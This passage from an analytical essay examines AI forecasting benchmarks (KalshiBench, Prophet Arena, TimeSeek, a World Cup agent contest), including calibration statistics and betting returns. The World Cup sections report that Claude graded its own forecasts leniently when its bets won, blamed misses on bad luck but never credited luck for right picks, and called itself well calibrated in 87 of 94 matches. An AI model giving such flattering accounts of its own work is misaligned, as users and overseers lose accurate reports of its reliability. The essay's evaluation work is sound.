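Two of Nel's other conclusions are less secure. The first is that only Claude's Brier score beat a constant forecast of the base rate. If the other models' answers are on the wrong scale, their Brier scores are wrong too. The second is that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, which Nel infers because GPT-5.2 reasoned at greatest length and had the highest ECE. But Qwen is worse than GPT-5.2 on the corrected measure, and the five models come from five developers and differ in much more than how long they reason.

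### Models that see the market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 model versions on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that adds 20 Kalshi events a day. An event such as the basketball championship contains several markets, one for each team. A search model collects news about the event, and each forecasting model receives the same news and current prices, then gives a probability for each market. The models forecast again each time half of the remaining time has passed, and the researchers drop forecasts made within three hours of settlement.

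The published results cover 72,136 markets on 1,367 events that had settled by 11 October 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sport. The last column of the table shows the average payout per dollar bet on the side the model favoured.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Returned per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
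| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | $0.96 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 0.054 | $0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 0.058 | $0.97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | $0.88 |

GPT-5's edge over the market was 0.003. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula implies that establishing an edge of that size would take more than 15,000 questions if GPT-5 and the market disagreed by 15 points, or about 1,700 if they disagreed by 5 points. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market price, but not that it was more accurate.

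Most of the models had a lower ECE than KalshiBench's best, but they weren't necessarily better calibrated, because the mix of questions also affects ECE. Prophet Arena has 53 markets per event on average, and in a contest with many possible winners most markets are long shots. An agent that says 1% when the true probability is 2% is off by only one percentage point. If many forecasts are like this, they pull the ECE towards zero.

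The models also received the market prices. When Yang and colleagues varied the information given to models on a sample of 100 events, models that received only prices did almost as well, on average, as models that received prices and news. Much of the models' apparent calibration may therefore come from the traders. Copying prices can't fully explain it, because the prices had a higher ECE than most of the models. But prices reflect traders' beliefs imperfectly, particularly when a market is quiet and its last trade is old. A model that smooths out such prices could look better calibrated than the market without having more information about the events.

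In the same sample, small changes to the wording of the prompt hardly affected the Brier scores. Also asking for the probability of No and averaging the two answers improved the ECE of four of the five models tested, which suggests a slight bias towards Yes. Asking for a plain Yes or No ten times and counting the Yes answers was much less accurate than asking for a probability. The ECEs were unstable, so a ranking by ECE could change with the choice of events. Grok 4's ECE was 0.117 on the 100 events and 0.043 on the full set, while GPT-5's was 0.020 and 0.042.

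A model can give consistent probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of all the models for giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%, but it had the worst expected calibration error (ECE). Writing about uncertainty doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Another language model rated how well each forecaster recognised uncertainty in its written reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.95 and Llama 4 Scout 2.87, but their ECEs were almost identical, at 0.061 and 0.060.

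### Why Brier scores and returns diverge

The returns in the table bear little relation to the Brier scores. GPT-4o came second on returns but 16th on Brier score, counting the market. DeepSeek-R1 would have had a better Brier score by answering 50% to every question, but it lost less money than Grok 4.

One reason is that with a fixed stake, it matters only whether the forecast is above or below the price (see the section on betting). In Yang and colleagues' example, an event has a 60% chance and a contract on it costs 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better (lower) expected Brier score than one of 90%, 0.26 against 0.33, but it leads the model to bet on No and lose money on average.

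A second reason is the benchmark's betting rule, which stakes a dollar on every market. A dollar buys two contracts at 50 cents but fifty at 2 cents, so long shots strongly affect returns but barely affect the Brier score. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents and the model says 4%. If 4% is correct, the expected payout is $2 for every dollar staked, but the model's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 better than the market's. If the true chance is 1%, the expected payout is 50 cents, and the model's expected score is 0.0008 worse.

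A few successful long shots can therefore decide the ranking. GPT-4o's average return of 97 cents has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 cents either way, which includes most of the other models' averages. No model broke even on average. As in Prediction Arena, we can't tell from the returns which models were well calibrated.

### Does an agent stay reliable as the deadline approaches?

Several of the models in Prophet Arena had better Brier scores than the market price when settlement was still far off. In the last hours before settlement, the market price had better scores than they did, because traders reacted to news faster than the models.

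*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) studied this pattern more closely and hid the market price from the models. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The markets settled between October 2025 and January 2026. The paper's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive score means the model beat the market price, and −0.5 means its Brier score was 50% worse than the market's. The table gives the results with web search for five of the models.

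| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | +0.118 | +0.085 | −0.084 | −0.132 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.022 | −0.095 | −0.250 | −0.401 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.311 | −0.344 | −0.373 | −0.955 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.579 | −0.595 | −0.510 | −1.018 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | −0.942 | −0.960 | −0.734 | −1.334 |
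| All five points | −0.068 | −0.214 | −0.252 | −0.312 | −0.615 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that reads the news can improve on early prices because they rest on few trades, while late prices reflect more information than a model can find with a few searches. The decline in skill is believable because it appears in nearly every model. Its size is harder to interpret, because the market's Brier score normally shrinks as settlement approaches. A model whose Brier score is 0.04 worse than the market's has a skill score of −0.2 if the market's score is 0.20, but −0.8 if the market's score is 0.05.

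The early lead is less certain than the decline. If the market price had a Brier score of 0.20 at the start, Claude's skill score would correspond to an edge of 0.033. That is only slightly above 0.030, roughly the smallest edge a test could reliably detect with 150 markets and 15-point disagreements. Claude often disagreed with the price by more than 15 points, which makes its results noisier. It was also the best of ten models, so its lead may partly reflect luck. The researchers give no confidence intervals. Pooling the five time points doesn't provide 750 independent questions, since each market settles only once.

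Losing to a late market price isn't evidence of poor calibration. As the section on betting showed, a calibrated agent can lose to traders who are better at telling which events will happen, and traders usually get better at this as settlement approaches. *TimeSeek* reports no calibration measure, so its results don't show whether the models became overconfident near the deadline or just failed to keep up with the news.

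Web search improved every model's overall score but made scores worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. It hurt most in politics, where GPT-5.2 almost matched the price without search (−0.005) but did far worse than the price with search (−0.484). Search helped most on questions about economic statistics, and its benefit was usually largest just before closing. Some of that benefit could be leakage, because the models searched after the events and relied on a date filter to exclude later information.

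### Does calibration depend on the subject?

Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared AI forecasts across six subjects in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They collected about 10,000 questions from January to July 2025 on Polymarket, Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold. They removed trivial questions, such as a daily coin flip, and sampled 25 on each subject. Four models answered these without any tools, first from the question alone and then with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created.

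GPT-5's results without news don't show that its calibration depends on the subject. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 for geopolitics, 0.17 for politics, 0.20 for both finance and entertainment, 0.23 for technology and 0.26 for sport. A perfectly calibrated agent that spreads 25 forecasts evenly over ten groups would average an ECE of about 0.20 by chance alone, so these scores look much like what a calibrated model would get on six small samples.

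GPT-4.1's ECEs, which reach 0.49 without news, are too large to be due to chance, but they probably reflect the same confusion of scales as in KalshiBench. On geopolitics, its answers were right 88% of the time, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 0.5 as its answer, the Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34, because right answers would score at most 0.25 and wrong ones at most 1. The paper's examples use both scales. In one, a model answers No with a confidence of 0.34, which makes sense only as a probability of Yes. In another, a model answers No with a confidence of 0.85, which the paper calls high.

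New information can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. One question asked whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered No, but it switched to Yes after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. Another question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. A model at first correctly took MATS for an academic programme, but it changed its answer to No after getting search results mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show. A correction table built from past forecasts wouldn't fix these mistakes, because they come from misreading the evidence rather than from a consistent bias in the forecasts.

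Yang and colleagues checked whether the mix of subjects affected accuracy. When they reduced sport to a quarter of the events, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128 and the market's from 0.188 to 0.149. Most of the improvement came from easier questions. The five models they compared stayed in the same order, but the check did not cover calibration.

*TimeSeek* found larger differences between subjects. Claude's skill score was +0.294 in sport and −0.609 in financial markets, with 30 markets in each. An agent that beats the market price on one subject may not beat it on another. These scores don't show whether its stated probabilities also become less trustworthy. Testing that would take at least several hundred forecasts per subject.

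### Catching up with human forecasters

The best-known claims about AI forecasters in 2026 compare them with people. Metaculus regularly matches a team of bots against a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. The score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, like a peer score between two entrants. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026.

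A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means a difference of less than half a percent. Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, so the data give no reason to think either team was better.

That doesn't show that the teams were equal. If the test was two-sided, a score of −0.26 with this p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −6.5 to +6. The professionals could still have been ahead by several points, but probably not by 11 or 20. The questions and the professionals' performance also vary between seasons, which may be why the gap grew between 2024 and 2025 even though developers were releasing better models.

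Such a score can't show whether the bots improved by becoming better calibrated or better at discriminating. Calibration alone can change the score a lot. In the section on scoring, forecasters C and D sorted the questions in exactly the same way, but D said 99% or 1% and C said 80% or 20%. Replacing D's numbers with C's would raise the log score by 43 points on Metaculus' scale. Replacing B's 90% and 10% with C's numbers would add only 4 points. The bots' gain of about 20 points since 2025 could therefore come entirely from less extreme forecasts, entirely from better research, or from both.

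The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI systems had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticised the claim. Superforecasters were clearly ahead when the benchmark began. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote early Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. The best language model scored 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when it couldn't.

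The meaning of parity depends on what the AI systems were allowed to see. In those early figures, access to the crowd's forecast accounted for 0.014 of the 0.040 gap between the best model and the superforecasters. ForecastBench's scoring of unsettled market questions also favours agents that stay close to the crowd, as the section on gaming explained. An agent could reach parity this way and still be of little use on a question that no market covers. Separate results for the questions based on data series, which have no crowd forecast to copy, would be more informative about the agent itself.

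Parity in Brier scores also leaves calibration open, since a forecaster can make up for overconfidence with better discrimination.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that people had previously dominated. The win shows that an AI can compete with the strongest human entrants over a season. But Aldous's simulations showed that the winner of a large field has usually been lucky as well as good, and we can't tell from a total of peer scores how often the winner's 90% forecasts came true.

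### Which way do the errors go?

Studies differ on whether language models are too confident. The models were overconfident in their own answers in KalshiBench but usually more cautious than the market in Prophet Arena. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market price was that high, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed a milder form of the same pattern. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this caution using markets that settled as Yes. Those markets alone can't prove underconfidence, because a model that gave lower probabilities to everything would show the same pattern.

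The difference probably has more to do with the information the models had than with the models themselves. KalshiBench's models had no news or market prices, and their stated confidence wasn't low enough to reflect that. Prophet Arena's models started from a market price that was already a good forecast, so their main choice was how far to depart from it.

*TimeSeek* tested Claude with search but without showing it the market price. On 81 occasions, Claude's forecast differed by more than 20 points from a price that was above 90 cents or below 10 cents. The outcome went Claude's way 19.8% of the time, and its Brier score was far worse than the market's. But the prices implied that this would happen less than 10% of the time, so Claude's disagreement may have contained some information. Its mistake was to differ from the price by too much, since a forecaster has a better expected Brier score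 than the market only if the true probability is closer to its forecast than to the price. On markets priced between 40 and 60 cents, Claude differed by more than 20 points on 68 occasions, and the outcome went its way 80.9% of the time. Several of these forecasts may be for the same market at different times, so both percentages are uncertain.

Lee and colleagues propose that an agent learn when to forecast for itself, when to search and when to adopt the market price. An agent that overrode the price only when traders were unsure would have avoided most of Claude's worst forecasts. The researchers haven't tested such a rule on new markets, and choosing it after seeing the results would exaggerate its benefit.

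There is little evidence on whether calibration carries over from one model version to the next. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.044 and 0.042, from lowest to highest effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.067 with reasoning and 0.073 without it. These comparisons hold the model fixed, so they are better evidence than KalshiBench about the effect of reasoning, and they show almost no effect. ECEs varied much more between models from different developers, and also between two models from the same developer, DeepSeek-V3 (0.061) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.165). A correction table made for one model may therefore not suit another from the same company.

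The calibration figures from KalshiBench, Prophet Arena, and Karkar and Chopra describe models from 2025 or earlier, while the claims that AI forecasts as well as people concern systems from 2026. FutureSearch's BTF-2 backtest provides some calibration data on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent with search, had a calibration error in Murphy's sense of 0.005 in BTF-2, compared with 0.020 for Claude Opus 4.5 in KalshiBench. Chance explains about 0.001 of the newer model's error and about 0.006 of the older one's, so it doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest could come from the newer model, the search tool or the questions, and only a test of both models on the same questions with the same tools could separate these causes.

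## What happens when agents forecast, bet and judge their own errors?

An agent can estimate probabilities well and still ignore them when it bets or explains a mistake. To detect this, a tester needs the agent's forecast, stake and later self-assessment for the same event. WC2026-Agents, the World Cup benchmark that Ding and colleagues published in July 2026, recorded all three for Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok.

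The agents, used in their ordinary consumer versions, forecast the normal-time result of all 104 matches. For each match, they could stake up to $100 of virtual money on one outcome or choose not to bet. The researchers treated a bookmaker's odds as a fifth forecaster.

We have to correct betting odds slightly before reading them as probabilities. For Brazil against Norway, a winning $1 bet returned $1.91 on Brazil, $3.60 on a draw and $4.10 on Norway. Dividing 1 by each number gives 52.4%, 27.8% and 24.4%, which add up to 104.5%. The extra 4.5% is the bookmaker's margin. Scaling the three down to total 100% gives Brazil 50.1%, a draw 26.6% and Norway 23.3%.

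### Brazil against Norway

Claude gave Brazil a 50% chance of winning, Norway 23% and a draw 27%, according to the project's public dataset, *wc2026 agents*. Claude reasoned that injuries had weakened Brazil's midfield and that Norway was slightly underpriced, so it staked $15 on Norway.

The recorded odds on Norway were too low to justify backing the less likely winner. Claude estimated Norway's chance of winning at 23%, so a dollar bet would return 0.23 × $4.10 = 94 cents on average. It needed odds above 4.35 to expect a profit. Claude may have seen better odds than the researchers recorded, since it did its own search and put the market's probability for Norway at 22%.

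Norway won 2–1 and Claude made $46.50. When it learned the score, Claude called its forecast partially correct and well calibrated, and the result lucky. It wrote that it had underestimated how badly Brazil's weakened midfield would fail to control the game. But Claude had only the score, which doesn't show who controlled the midfield. Its explanation combines its pre-match notes with the result.

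The agent described in the first section, which gave Brazil 55% and lost $40, called its forecast incorrect. The two forecasts were about equally bad, with Brier scores of 0.92 (Claude) and 1.01 on the three-outcome scale from 0 to 2. Both agents thought Norway was the least likely winner, and they differed most in whether they had made money.

### Four similar forecasters

Over the whole tournament, the agents were almost as accurate as the bookmaker. The best agent had a Brier score of 0.471, and the bookmaker had 0.469. The table shows the number of matches in which the most likely outcome occurred and the Brier scores for each stage.

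| Forecaster | Right picks out of 104 | Brier score, group stage | Brier score, knockout stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 69 | 0.489 | 0.428 |
| ChatGPT | 71 | 0.493 | 0.429 |
| Gemini | 68 | 0.485 | 0.477 |
| Grok | 71 | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| Bookmaker | 71 | 0.486 | 0.431 |

Gemini was slightly ahead of the bookmaker in the group stage, and the other three were slightly ahead of it in the knockout stage. Differences this small are probably luck. Other tests on the same World Cup had similar results. *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026) cites one in which the best of 13 systems did only slightly better than the betting market, and another in which six models did about as well as always backing the favourite.

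Ding and colleagues' four agents were all underconfident in their top picks, as was the bookmaker. The agents' ECEs ranged from 0.068 to 0.116. A perfectly calibrated agent with 104 forecasts in six equal groups would average an ECE of about 0.09, so these values alone don't show miscalibration. The direction of the errors is more informative. In the first 94 matches, Claude's top picks had an average probability of 60%, and 63 of them (67%) were right. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

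The agents' agreement adds little to this evidence. They had the same top pick in 92% of matches, and in at least 25 matches all four made the same wrong pick. If favourites happened to do well that summer, every forecaster who followed them would look underconfident.

### How much of the return was luck?

Returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%, varying much more than accuracy. Ding and colleagues report that staking $100 on the bookmaker's favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any agent made. That is a 10.0% return on the $10,400 staked. Grok's rate of return was slightly higher, at 10.3%, but it earned fewer dollars because it staked less.

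We can estimate the luck in such returns from the odds. If a $1 bet pays o dollars when it wins, and the odds are fair, the standard deviation of its profit is √(o − 1). For n independent bets of equal size, the standard deviation of the return is therefore

√((o − 1)/n).

The average return on 104 bets has a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for favourites at odds of 1.6, and 17 points for outsiders at odds of 4. The flat rule's profit was therefore only about 1.3 standard deviations above zero. The profit and the underconfidence are also the same finding, since backing favourites makes money when they win more often than their odds imply.

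Claude made 66 bets in the first 94 matches and lost $290 of the $1,389 it staked, a return of −21%. If its own probabilities were right, the standard deviation of its profit was about $240, or 17% of the money staked. A loss of this size is quite possible for a bettor that would break even on average.

Chance could also explain the 28-point gap between the best and worst agents. If four equally skilled bettors bet independently and their returns have a standard deviation of 13 points, the best and worst will finish about 27 points apart on average. This comparison is rough because the agents' bets overlapped, but the returns don't show that any of the four was a better bettor.

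Ding and colleagues also claim that betting against the bookmaker's favourite lost money for all four agents. In their own results it lost money for three, but Grok made 33% on its five such bets. Grok's profit doesn't show that the practice works, because the return on five equal bets at odds of 4 has a standard deviation of 77 percentage points. Claude lost 24% on its 38 such bets in the first 94 matches, but the standard deviation for those was about 32 points. The tournament was too short to tell whether betting against the favourite is a good idea.

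### What the stakes reveal

Stakes are better evidence of self-knowledge than returns, because the agent chooses them before it knows the result. The correlation between an agent's stake and the probability it gave its top pick ranged from −0.20 to 0.85. The agent at 0.85 bet more when it was surer who would win. A bet doesn't have to be on the top pick, so the agent at −0.20 didn't necessarily bet more when it was less sure of its bets.

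Claude's record in *wc2026 agents* shows how such a negative correlation can arise. Across its 66 bets, the size of its stake correlated at −0.19 with the probability of its top pick, but at +0.61 with the probability of the outcome it backed. Claude often gave a strong favourite a high probability and then put a small stake on the draw or the outsider.

Claude also skipped 28 matches, and its top picks in those had an average probability of 69%, compared with 56% in the matches it bet on. It may have skipped them because of the odds rather than doubt, since a likely outcome is worth betting on only if its probability is higher than the odds imply. For example, Claude gave Germany a 92% chance against Curaçao, but at odds of 1.04 a bet on Germany needs a 96% chance to break even.

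We can therefore check Claude's stakes against the profit its own probabilities implied at the recorded odds.

| Claude's bets, matches 1–94 | Number | Average stake | Profit implied by its probabilities | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the bookmaker's favourite | 28 | $27 | −$28 | −$136 |
| Against the bookmaker's favourite | 38 | $17 | +$42 | −$155 |

Claude staked more on bets where its own forecasts implied a lower expected return. Its largest stake was $40 on Argentina to beat Austria, at odds of 1.42. Claude gave Argentina a 64% chance of winning, which implied an average return of 91 cents per dollar staked. Argentina won, and Claude wrote afterwards that the bet had been correct.

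If Claude doubted its own forecasts, that could explain its smaller stakes on outsiders, but not its large stakes on favourites. If it trusted the bookmaker's odds more than its own forecasts, it should have expected to lose the margin built into those odds on every bet, and so placed none. It appears to have sized its bets by its chance of winning rather than its expected gain.

Claude could calculate stakes with a better rule, the Kelly criterion, but it bet far more than the rule supported. After losing $25 on South Korea, it wrote that its own Kelly calculation had supported a stake of about $1. After losing $15 on Côte d'Ivoire, it put the Kelly stake at 45 cents.

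An agent that knows which of its forecasts are good should also do better, relative to the bookmaker, in the matches it bets on than in the ones it skips. Claude's average log score was 0.003 worse than the bookmaker's in the matches it bet on and 0.007 better in the ones it skipped. Both differences are close to zero, so there is no sign that Claude could tell which of its forecasts were better than the odds.

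Its betting also changed abruptly during the tournament. All 13 of its bets in the first 16 matches were on the bookmaker's favourite, but 38 of its next 53 bets were against the favourite. Ding and colleagues warn that providers may update their models mid-tournament, which could explain the change. A single correlation for the whole tournament therefore combines two different betting policies.

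### Betting against one's own forecast

Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for recording and auditing agents' reasoning, ran a larger contest during the same World Cup. Over 39 days, 56 agents bet on Polymarket while the company's software logged their beliefs, probabilities and decisions. The company scored the agents on profit, and also on whether their bets fitted their stated probabilities, whether they beat the market's closing price and whether they updated correctly on new information.

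The company says that in 24% of the bets, the agent bet against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. It describes the expensive mistakes as cases where agents formed a view and then acted against it. These figures come from the company's own press release and support the case for its product.

Betting against the most likely outcome can be reasonable. Suppose an agent gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning and Norway 23%, and contracts that pay $1 if the team wins cost 55 cents for Brazil and 20 cents for Norway. The agent expects to lose 5 cents on a Brazil contract and gain 3 cents on a Norway contract, so if it buys one of them, it should buy Norway, even though it thinks Brazil is more than twice as likely to win. An agent that already holds many Brazil contracts might also buy Norway to reduce its risk, even at a slightly unfavourable price.

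Claude bet against its own top pick in 36 of 66 bets (55%), so it would have looked much worse than the agents in Stair AI's contest by this measure. Yet 28 of those 36 bets had a positive expected profit by Claude's own probabilities, compared with 11 of its 30 bets on its top pick. The measure would therefore have flagged mostly bets that were consistent with Claude's beliefs. A better measure would count bets where the price was higher than the agent's own probability for the outcome it backed.

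Stair AI also reports that 68% of the agents, or about 38 of the 56, would have made more money by sizing their bets to match their stated probabilities. This is more direct evidence of what inconsistency cost the agents, but Stair AI doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculated the alternative stakes. If it made stakes proportional to probabilities, it moved money towards favourites, which did unusually well in this tournament. Since the agents all bet on the same matches, that could explain all 38 improvements. Repeating the calculation for another tournament would show whether the result holds up.

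### Admitting an error when the score is known

After each match, the agents in WC2026-Agents labelled their own forecast correct, partially correct or incorrect. They labelled between 36% and 86% of their wrong picks "incorrect", depending on the agent. Ding and colleagues interpret this range as a difference in how honestly the agents assess themselves. But the agents already had the score, so the labels can't show whether an agent recognised a weak forecast before the match.

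"Incorrect" may not always be the honest label, either. An agent that gave its pick 55% also gave itself a 45% chance of being wrong, so it might reasonably call a miss partially correct. Agents that reasoned this way would judge their confident misses more harshly, but Claude hardly did. It had given its picks an average probability of 57% in the misses it called incorrect and 53% in its other misses. It called its forecast incorrect when Ecuador, its 38% pick, lost to Côte d'Ivoire, but partially correct when England, its 79% pick, drew with Ghana.

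Claude's labels followed its bets more closely than its probabilities. The table shows how it labelled its forecasts in the first 94 matches.

| Top pick | Bet | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Won | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | None | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Lost | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Wrong | Won | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | None | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Lost | 0 | 4 | 13 |

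Claude never called a forecast incorrect when its bet had won. When its pick was right but its bet lost, it usually called the forecast only partially correct. It seems to have graded the forecast and the bet together, which is a natural way to read a question about how things went. As a result, an agent's rate of admitted errors depends partly on how often it bets against its own pick. An agent that always bets on its top pick can't win a bet when that pick is wrong, so it has fewer reasons to grade a wrong forecast leniently.

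Ding and colleagues describe the differences between agents in self-knowledge as large and stable, but the rate at which Claude called its misses incorrect fell during the contest. It called all ten of its misses in the first 16 matches incorrect, and then only five of its next 21 misses. The drop came at about the same time as its change in betting. The drop accounts for part of the pattern in the table, but the pattern also appears within the later matches, where Claude called four of its eight misses with losing bets incorrect and none of its eight misses with winning bets.

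Claude also attributed luck unevenly. It called itself unlucky after ten of its 31 misses but never lucky after its 63 right picks, although its own probabilities implied only about 56 right picks. It judged its forecast well calibrated in 87 of the 94 matches, but nobody can judge calibration from a single match.

These reviews may still help a developer who wants to know what an agent will tell its users after a mistake. In their self-assessments, the four agents most often said they had given too much weight to the quality of the favourite's squad (40%) or its attack (38%). But lowering favourites' probabilities to correct for this would have made the forecasts worse in this tournament, because favourites won more often than the agents expected. The agents looked overconfident in favourites when each miss was reviewed separately, but the full record suggests they were underconfident.

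A review before the match can at least change the forecast. Varghese and colleagues tried this in the last 56 matches, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four roles. One agent studied statistics and another studied news, and each named the three most likely exact scores with probabilities. A third agent criticised both forecasts, and a fourth wrote the final one.

The news agent gave its three scores a combined probability of 39% on average, and one of them was correct in 41% of matches. The final forecast also gave its three scores 39%, but one of them was correct in only 32% of matches. Varghese and colleagues conclude that the extra stages didn't reliably improve on the better specialist. A gap of five matches out of 56 could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that the review made the forecasts worse. The reviewer may also have had little disagreement to resolve, because the two specialists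 shared at least two of their three scores in 50 matches.

### A direct test of foresight

A better contest would collect and timestamp both the agent's forecast and its assessment of that forecast before the outcome is known. For each question, the agent would first give its probabilities without seeing a market price. It would also predict how much better or worse its Brier score will be than the market's, and choose whether to keep or withdraw the forecast. The organisers would then reveal the price, let the agent revise its probabilities and choose how much of a fresh $100 to stake, and timestamp these answers too.

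The agent has to predict its score before it sees the price, because afterwards its probabilities already determine the answer. If it believes probabilities pᵢ for the possible outcomes and the market gives mᵢ, it expects to beat the market's Brier score by

Σ (pᵢ − mᵢ)².

This is never negative, so an agent that knows the price and still disagrees with it must expect to do better than the market. If it expects to do worse, it should change its forecast. Before it sees the price, it can give Brazil 55% and still expect the market to be better informed without contradicting itself.

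Withdrawal also needs a safeguard, because an agent would have no reason to take care over a forecast it planned to withdraw if withdrawn forecasts never counted. The organisers could count a random tenth of them anyway, without telling the agent which ones. They would still publish Brier scores for all forecasts, as in the earlier abstention test.

If the agent knows its weak spots, its edge over the market should be larger on the forecasts it keeps than on those it withdraws, and its predicted gaps should be close to the actual ones. It should do better at this than a simple rule based on the subject and the time until settlement, and better than a second model that sees only the forecast and its written reasoning. If it doesn't beat the second model, it may know nothing about its reliability that an outsider couldn't work out.

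The organisers would use the stakes to test whether the agent acts on its revised probabilities. They would count the bets that should lose money on average according to the agent's own probabilities, and check whether its edge is larger on bets where it stakes more. They should compare bets with similar expected profits, because otherwise a large stake may reflect only a large disagreement with the price.

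One World Cup provides far too few questions for such a test. Under the previous section's assumptions, detecting an overall edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions. Detecting a difference of that size between the forecasts an agent keeps and those it withdraws takes about 1,400, four times as many, even if the agent withdraws exactly half. Organisers would have to run the test over several football seasons or on a large set of questions from many subjects, and keep the model version fixed throughout.

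They could also separate self-criticism from hindsight by telling copies of the agent different results. One copy would learn that Norway beat Brazil, and another would be told that Brazil had won. Both would then assess the same forecast and the evidence behind it. If the first said it had relied too much on Brazil's reputation and the second said it had worried too much about Brazil's injuries, their criticisms would depend on the reported score rather than on any flaw in the forecast.
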